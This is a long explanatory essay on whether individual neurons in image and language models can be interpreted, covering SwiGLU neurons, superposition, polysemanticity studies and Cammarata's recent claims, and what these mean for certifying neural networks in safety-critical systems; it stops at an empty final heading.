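# Whether individual neurons in large networks can be interpreted, and what that means for certifying deep learning systems

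## What a neuron is and why certifiers want to read a system

An artificial neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers. Engineers choose how the parts connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers, often billions of them, until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody decides what any single number is for. This frustrates scientists who want to know how a network works, but it is a bigger problem for the people who certify aircraft, medical devices and other equipment that lives depend on, because they are used to reading the software.

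A network's smallest working parts are its neurons, and whether anyone can read the network depends partly on whether a person can say what each neuron does. For years, most researchers thought a person usually could not. The boldest challenge to that view in late 2026 was Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire.

### From a weighted sum to a SwiGLU neuron

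The simplest kind of neuron multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. One common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and −4, the inputs 2 and 1 give a total of 2, so it outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 2 give a total of −5, so it outputs 0. This output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron with a large activation fires strongly.

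Large language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer of the model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

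$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The neurons at issue here are the hidden units in the middle of the MLP blocks.

In most current models these neurons are more elaborate than the ReLU kind. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the design, called SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream. The gate sum goes through a smoothed version of ReLU known as Swish or SiLU, Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The other sum, the up-projection, goes through no nonlinearity at all. The neuron's activation is the product of the two results, and the neuron adds that activation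 times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the whole contribution of one neuron as

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where *x* is the residual stream after a rescaling step.

To see what the second sum changes, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers and the neuron has gate weights (1, 0), up-projection weights (0, 1) and output vector (1, 0.5). The gate sum is then the first number in the stream, and the up-projection is the second.

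| Residual stream | Swish of gate sum | Up-projection | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (5.72, 2.86) |
| (3, −2) | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | (−5.72, −2.86) |
| (−3, 2) | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 | (−0.28, −0.14) |
| (−3, −2) | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.14) |

The gate is open when the gate sum is well above zero. Flipping the sign of the up-projection then turns a strong push along the output vector into an equally strong push against it. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing. A SwiGLU neuron can also subtract it, so it has two poles, one for each sign of its activation, and each pole may have its own role. The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in an earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, that reversing the signs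 of both the up-projection weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

The last two rows of the table sometimes matter, though they look negligible and people usually treat them that way. The final layer of the open model OLMo-7B contains a neuron whose output vector points towards the token "again". On a sample of about 20 million tokens, its activations ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, and the strongest ones had no obvious connection with "again". Gerstner and Schütze found the connection only when they sorted the activations by the signs of both sums. When both sums were negative, the activation never rose above 1.58, but "again" was often the correct next token or at least a plausible one. A single pole can therefore mix two kinds of firing, and looking only at the strongest examples will miss the weaker kind.

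### What it would take to read one

Reading a neuron means giving a short description that predicts when it fires and how its firing affects the model's output. These are separate predictions because the gate and up-projection weights determine when the neuron fires, while the output vector determines what it adds, and the formula doesn't require the two to concern the same subject.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Strengthening it makes the model favour words related to war. Together, these two descriptions show that the unit is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but either alone would mislead. The paper also compares ways of writing descriptions across four models. Descriptions based on the texts that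 make a unit fire were better than descriptions based on its output at predicting what else would make it fire, but generally worse at predicting its effect. The gaps were as large as 15 to 30 percent.

The mismatch can also make a simple neuron look incoherent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which contributes "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron responds to two unrelated topics. An existing automated description of what makes it fire does not mention John. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

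Gerstner and Schütze examined how often neurons add something other than what they respond to by comparing the directions of neurons' weight vectors in twelve models. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of neurons had an output vector that clearly overlapped with either of the vectors that determine their firing, using a cutoff of 0.5 cosine similarity (an angle of 60 degrees). The share reached half in some early-middle layers. This suggests that most neurons add something other than what they respond to, but geometry is a rough guide to meaning because nearly perpendicular vectors can stand for much the same concept. In one of their case studies, an OLMo neuron responds to signs that the next word will be "today" or "nowadays" and promotes "these", as in "these days". They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so the case studies show how a gap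 can arise but are little evidence of how often neurons make sense.

The standard intervention for checking a claim about a neuron's effect is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and seeing how the output changes. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much of the model's preference for "are" over "is" remained when they ablated every unit outside a chosen set. They mostly used averages. Zero is simpler, but the rest of the network may rarely encounter that value, in which case the change in output is partly a reaction to an unusual input.

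### How many there are

All this concerns one neuron at a time, and large models have hundreds of thousands or millions of them. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 32 layers for the 8B model, with 14,336 MLP neurons in each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the MLP neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has about 6.7 million neurons.

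With two poles per neuron, the 8B model has 917,504 poles to describe. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 76,000 hours, or about 38 working years, and this is a small model by current standards. In practice, other AI models have to write the descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), for example, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and summarised the results. A person reviewing a large network would mostly be reading machine-written summaries, and would need some reason to trust them.

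### What certifiers do

Certification is a formal finding by an authority or an accredited body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. An audit is looser: someone other than the builder examines the system, and the result may be a list of faults and no certificate. The difference matters for what a partial reading is worth. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that someone has retrained, and an auditor can use a lead like that even if most of the network stays obscure. A certifier has to reach a conclusion about the whole system. How much evidence that takes depends on the assurance level, a grade set by how bad a failure would be. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to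 E, where it would have no effect on safety. (The letters are no guide across industries. In the medical-device software standard IEC 62304, class A is the mildest, and class C covers possible death or serious injury.)

Reading the code is part of that evidence, alongside testing and analysis. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, check that the comparison is in the right direction, and work out what happens at exactly 500. The reviewer can also ask why any given line is there and expect an answer that traces back to a requirement.

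None of this carries over to a neural network. The code that runs one is short and readable, but it would run just as well with random weights, and a reviewer has no explanation for why each weight has the value it does. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, attributes the problem to the training process and the weights, which take the place of source code but are not specified in the requirements document. The paper also argues that networks are non-deterministic, but this is a weaker point, because a network with frozen weights and no random sampling can be made to give the same output for the same input every time.

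Interpretability researchers have seen their task in a similar way for some time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that likens the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If that succeeded, certifiers would have something like the document they are used to.

### The argument from unreadability

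The worry about certifying neural networks comes down to a short argument:

1. Certification for critical use rests on inspection: somebody must be able to read what the builders made and check it against the requirements.
2. Nobody can inspect a trained network in that way.
3. So nobody can properly certify a trained network for critical use.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees with it has to say which premise is wrong. People who accept both premises want to keep such networks out of critical systems.

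Recent work on neurons challenges the claim that networks cannot be inspected. Cammarata goes furthest, estimating from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Tigges and colleagues argue more cautiously that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture, while granting that some neurons respond to unrelated things. The older view is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap (superposition), so single neurons are the wrong thing to read. Many researchers who held this view still expected inspection to become possible eventually, because they hoped to extract readable units by other means.

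Interpreting individual neurons would not be enough to certify a model, though, because someone could describe every neuron accurately and still not know whether their combined effect meets a requirement. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

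Others reject the claim that certification must rest on inspection. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for certifying systems whose insides the assessor never sees. Formal verification instead uses a solver to prove from the weights that a network satisfies a precisely stated property, as Katz and colleagues did for a network version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The solver processes every weight, but no person has to understand any of them, so whether this counts as "inspection" depends on why the certifier wanted inspection. Formal verification also scales badly. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, around a hundredth of the number in Llama-3.1-8B. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of the available methods, including formal verification, monitoring a network while it runs and restricting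 its architecture. The review found that each method covers only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

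## The case that single neurons have no readable role

The belief that nobody can inspect a trained network owes much to a view about neurons that developed between 2013 and 2023. Researchers who hold this view think a typical neuron helps to represent many unrelated features at once, so any short description of the neuron will often be wrong, however long anyone studies it.

### How the view took hold

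In 2013 the usual way to learn what a hidden unit did was to collect the images that made it fire most and see what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, repeated the exercise with random mixtures of units as a control. Write φ(*x*) for the list of activations that an image *x* produces in some layer. The usual method searches a set of images for the ones that maximise

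$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where *e*ᵢ is a vector that picks out unit *i* and ignores the rest. They replaced *e*ᵢ with a random vector, which blends all the units in random proportions. They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early image classifier. For one digit unit, the top images all had a round stroke at the upper left. For one random blend, they all had a loop at the lower left. The blends looked as meaningful as the units, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in the whole space of activations.

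They judged this by eye, from a handful of top images per direction. If almost any direction passes that test, the test may be too easy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

Other researchers found units whose top images had no obvious theme. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes one whose best-matching synthetic image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in *Zoom In* (2020). It fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had some subtle feature in common, the team looked at images optimised to make the neuron fire. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny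 car fronts, so the team ruled out a shared feature, although researchers have since disputed that reading.

*Zoom In* reports that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believed the typical one was understandable. They worried about the exceptions, neurons with several meanings, because the connections between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider one at a time. A certifier would have the same problem, since even an accurate list of each neuron's meanings might not reveal what the network computes.

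Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To find out how typical this was, a blinded annotator (one of the authors) scored neurons alongside features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, had extracted from the same layer. A high score required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the texts that made the unit fire and the tokens it promoted. The study sampled from 11 intervals spanning each unit's activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one examines only their strongest activations.

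The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of an extracted feature scored 12. In a separate test, the language model Claude judged from a written description whether a unit would promote a given token. It was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for extracted features, compared with 50% for guessing.

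This is the strongest single result against interpreting individual neurons, but it comes from a tiny network and one annotator. The layer is also extremely crowded, with only 512 neurons to process English, Korean and computer code. If crowding makes neurons unreadable, those in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 900 times as many, might be easier to interpret.

Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues did the work, stated the conclusion without those qualifications in a summary for general readers. It wrote that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". It also wrote that certifying a model as safe is hard partly because we do not know why networks behave as they do.

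### Three features in two dimensions

All this is evidence that neurons are hard to read, and the case became much stronger once researchers could explain why. The main explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do this, and worked out when it improves their performance.

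In the smallest interesting case, a network has to store three features using two numbers. It could give two of the features a number each and drop the third. Alternatively, it could give every feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between any two of these directions (their dot product) is −0.5. To store an input, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. Unit 1 therefore holds *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃, and unit 2 holds 0.87*x*₂ − 0.87*x*₃. To get the features back, the network takes the dot product of the stored pair with each direction and applies a ReLU. In symbols,

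$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

where the columns of *W* are the three directions and *b* is an adjustable offset, here zero.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.87 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.87 | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
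| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.43 | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the scheme recovers it exactly, because the overlaps push the two absent features below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are present, each reduces the other's output. Two features of equal strength both come back at half strength, and if one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one vanishes. If all three are present at full strength, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input.

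Neither unit has a role of its own. A value of −0.5 on unit 1 could mean feature 2 or feature 3, and only the other unit's value shows which. Unit 1 seems to respond mostly to feature 1 in the table only because of how the triangle is oriented. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees leaves the overlaps and outputs unchanged, but unit 1's responses to the three features become 0.97, −0.71 and −0.26.

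Whether the triangle is more accurate than dropping a feature depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either absent or fully present, with probability *p*, independently of the others. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Dropping the third feature and always guessing its average value gives an average error of *p* − *p*². If features are present 5% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.004, about a twelfth of the 0.048 from dropping a feature. If they are present half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice that of dropping a feature. The two errors are equal when features are present a third of the time.

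Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in networks they trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap positively, so one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, and the network learned a negative offset to cancel this. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same design with equally important features and also describes an intermediate state, where the directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

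A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so features are far easier to pack into a space with more dimensions. Most features of language are also rare. Very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for instance, but a model that predicts text well can use an enormous number of facts like that. If it stores more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons must respond to several features, because there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

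One weakness of the argument is that the two units in the example are linear, which is why the triangle can rotate freely. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the directions would change what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a basis. They expect it to encourage features to line up with neurons, but not to guarantee it. So superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but not that most are.

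Nobody can count the features in a language model, because there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. On that definition, a bigger model might need less superposition. They also wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise to real networks.

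### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, though people often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing. There are other explanations, with different consequences for anyone trying to interpret the network.

A layer may have enough neurons to give each feature its own and still spread each feature across several. Suppose two neurons output A + B and A − B, where A and B are the strengths of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but adding their outputs and halving the total gives A exactly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this possibility, and in such a network the features can be read by finding the right combinations of neurons. That isn't enough with superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because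 no change of axes can give three features a dimension each in a two-dimensional space.

The Polytope Lens paper also points out that the strength of an activation can matter as well as its direction. Scaling up the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction may have different effects at weak and strong activations. A neuron that means different things at different strengths would look polysemantic in a list of examples, but a reader could in principle describe each range of strengths separately.

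Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can have two meanings even without superposition. In their example, a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. That neuron responds identically to A and B, so it has no hidden features to disentangle. They had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

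Polysemantic neurons may also arise by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks developed them despite having spare capacity, because the random starting weights had placed those neurons near several concepts.

A neuron may sometimes seem to have no readable role because the person examining it lacks the right concept. Elhage and colleagues wanted their definition of a feature to include things people don't yet understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover. A neuron devoted to that structure would have a single role, but an annotator who lacked the concept would see an odd mixture of molecules. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) argues against reading neurons at all, because people have a finite stock of meanings and a neuron may not map clearly onto any of them. That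 may be right, but it doesn't show that the neuron has no consistent role.

### Evidence from larger networks

The later studies people cite for this view are uneven, partly because they don't all test the same kind of unit. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, returned to AlexNet and compared its neurons with principal components, which are directions in activation space. The first is chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible, and each later one to capture as much as possible of what remains.

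For each neuron or component, 22 people saw a strip of image patches ordered from one end of its range to the other, next to a shuffled copy, and were asked which one changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with the components in every layer, and the gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This is a better test than looking only at the images that activate a unit most, because it covers the whole range and has a right answer. But it favours units that change smoothly. A neuron that responded to almost nothing except bicycles, for example, might be easy to describe but would do badly on this test.

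Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, while it takes 2,782 neurons to do the same. Principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance, so neurons could not have done better, but the gap does show that AlexNet's neurons vary together a great deal. It is more telling that, in most layers, removing the top components hurt the network's accuracy more than removing the top neurons. These results suggest that AlexNet spreads information across neurons. They aren't evidence of superposition, since there can never be more principal components than neurons.

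Haider and colleagues studied the language model Llama-3.2-3B as released, along with versions of GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT that they had fine-tuned to classify texts. They ranked each model's units by how strongly the units responded to each class, then checked whether the same units ranked highly for different classes. In GPT-2, the top 30% of units for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets of that size. They take this as a sign of widespread polysemanticity. But by this measure, a unit would also count as polysemantic if it responded to film reviews in general or activated strongly on nearly any text.

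More interestingly, the strengths of a unit's activations for a given class formed roughly a bell curve, and in the most responsive units the curves for different classes had different centres. Llama's unit 1525, for example, was mostly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about microprocessors, those towards the top included business language such as "subscription plans", and those near the bottom mentioned marathon runners.

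To test whether the model used the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make it fail on one class without affecting the others. In one condition they always set units to zero, and in the other they did so only when the activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the target class. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two models where the effect was largest.

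| Model and dataset | Target class, whole unit | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole unit | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
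| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, blocking the ranges for a target class wipes out that class and does much less harm to the others. In Llama, blocking them still lowers the other classes by 48 to 66 points, so the ranges can't be very separate. GPT-2 had been fine-tuned to distinguish these same classes, which may be why its ranges are more separate. Haider and colleagues also intervened on many neurons at once (half the units in a layer in GPT-2, 30% in Llama), so their results provide little evidence about any single neuron.

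A bigger problem with using this study as evidence that neurons have no readable role is that its units are coordinates of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates individually, so they don't form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, and there was little reason to expect a single coordinate to have a role. A nonlinearity does act on each neuron in the middle of the MLP blocks, so the study's result may not carry over to them.

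*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counts the meanings of individual neurons in language models. The system collects the passages that make a neuron fire most, and one AI agent writes a broad description of everything they might have in common. Other agents break the description into separate conditions and group similar ones, and each group counts as one meaning. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues then rewrote each description repeatedly to better predict how strongly the neuron would fire. In Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual firing rose from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52, which still leaves much of the firing unpredicted.

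Five meanings per neuron is the number that worried Olah and colleagues, but these counts are rough. The first agent is instructed to keep every plausible cue, which raises the count. Grouping by input alone also raises it, and would give Llama's "John" neuron two meanings although it does one thing. On the other hand, the system may miss some meanings because it looks only at the strongest firings, and Bricken and colleagues had found much of the inconsistency in weaker ones. The difference between the models is probably more reliable than the counts, since the same procedure produced both. It suggests that polysemanticity varies with the model, and that having more neurons doesn't necessarily reduce it.

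*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that superposition happens in real language models. The researchers tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word is part of a particular compound. For each feature they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect the feature from neuron activations, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe does well with one neuron, that neuron may be devoted to the feature, but if it needs several, the feature is probably spread across them.

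As the theory predicts, Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified a phrase reliably, but a small group of them together did. The researchers estimated from the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, however, single neurons seemed to respond only to broad properties of the context, such as being in French or being Python code. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, because showing that a neuron responds to only one thing means ruling out everything else it might respond to, and they thought the methods of the time could not do that.

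## The case that single neurons can be read

Researchers who think single neurons can be read accept that annotators have often found nothing coherent in them. They blame the tools, faults in the networks under study, and the habit of judging a neuron only by what makes it fire. Cammarata takes the strongest position. He helped produce some of the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and he now thinks he and much of the field misread it.

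Researchers have hoped since the early days of interpretability that individual neurons have meanings. Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation* that because each layer works on the outputs of the layer before, those outputs might be meaningful quantities. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with Network Dissection, which compares the part of a picture where a unit fires with regions people have labelled as particular objects, materials or textures. Many units matched one label well. A 2021 paper on "multimodal neurons", co-written by Cammarata, described units in OpenAI's CLIP model that responded to one subject in several forms. For example, the Spider-Man neuron fired for photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero and the written word "spider".

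The history of reading single neurons is shorter for language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2021 that treated MLP neurons as detectors of text patterns, each promoting certain words. It also cites later work that found small sets of neurons doing arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting that a number lies in a particular range.

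### The cat-and-car neuron again

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron after Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. A Chinese trade-press summary of his essay, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that make it fire, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it most.

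The 2020 team had ruled out a shared feature after generating images that made the neuron fire as strongly as possible. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata thinks this method misled them. Cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs that an optimiser can raise the activation by adding parts of them, and a person viewing the result then concludes that the neuron detects animals. His newer method forces the generated image to excite the neuron by the same route that real photographs do.

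"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" in that it also covers the flames and the water jets. But it is so loose that anyone looking for V shapes will find them in plenty of photographs. In a convincing test, people would rate new images for V shapes without knowing how the neuron responded, and researchers would then compare the ratings with the neuron's activations.

Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. In 2019, he and Olah found a car detector that seemed to pass its signal into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across those neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons recover it. On the new interpretation, which 雷峰网 describes in more detail, the "dog" neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks symmetrical. They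 only looked like dog neurons because the training set has far more dogs than cars. Later circuits for cars and for dogs both use the information that something is facing forwards.

Superposition requires both overlapping features and weights that recover them, as in the example of three features in two dimensions. If a signal spreads across several neurons and nothing recovers it, the network isn't storing it there. Cammarata adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. This argument undermines a famous example from an image model, but it doesn't explain the early-layer neurons that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found in the Pythia language models in 2023. Those neurons fired on many unrelated phrases and could identify a phrase only as a group.

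### What happens when a network has less room

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier finding to flaws in the original design, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret.

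Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A neuron in a small network might respond to every kind of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds. If a network used superposition to cope with having too few neurons, shrinking it should make each neuron respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata's smaller networks instead learned broader categories.

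According to 雷峰网, the most extreme version of the experiment cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected the various kinds of circle.

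The result may be weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network superposes features only when they are rare enough, and it drops the less important ones when they are common. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition in a layer that detects them. The rare facts that a language model has to store would be a harder test. The result also depends on how readily the judges called a neuron interpretable. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves, so a figure of 99–100% is stronger evidence if the same judges reject most random combinations.

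### How a neuron acquires extra meanings

As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that most polysemantic neurons form through a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then comes to detect related patterns during training, and then patterns related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It later came to fire on "diy" as well, and then on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would list two unrelated triggers. The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before Cammarata had observed how neurons develop during training.

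雷峰网 illustrates how far such a chain might go with an image neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers. Its associations spread along several lines, to other yellow things, round things, dogs that appear in flower fields, and eventually green broccoli. Each step is understandable, although the two ends have little to do with each other.

If a network superposes features, knowing one of a neuron's meanings should reveal almost nothing about the rest, because the network could have grouped its features in many almost equally good ways. If recursive generalization is right, by contrast, each new meaning should grow out of one the neuron already has. Researchers can check the order in which meanings appear by saving copies of the network during training. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1's original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers. He followed the least legible neurons he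 could find and reports that they were taking on reasonable meanings close to those they already had.

A lot depends on what counts as adjacent. A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so finding one afterwards proves little. The training record helps because it fixes the order of the steps, but somebody still has to judge whether each step is natural. One test would be to show judges a neuron's real offshoot next to one from a different neuron and ask them to pick the real one. If they couldn't do so reliably, the apparent connections would be a product of the stories told about them.

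Even a sensible offshoot makes it hard for a reader to predict when the neuron fires, since nobody would guess "do it yourself" from "iy". A description of the whole tree may need to be fairly long, and a certifier would want to know how anyone established that it was complete.

### Where the 90% comes from

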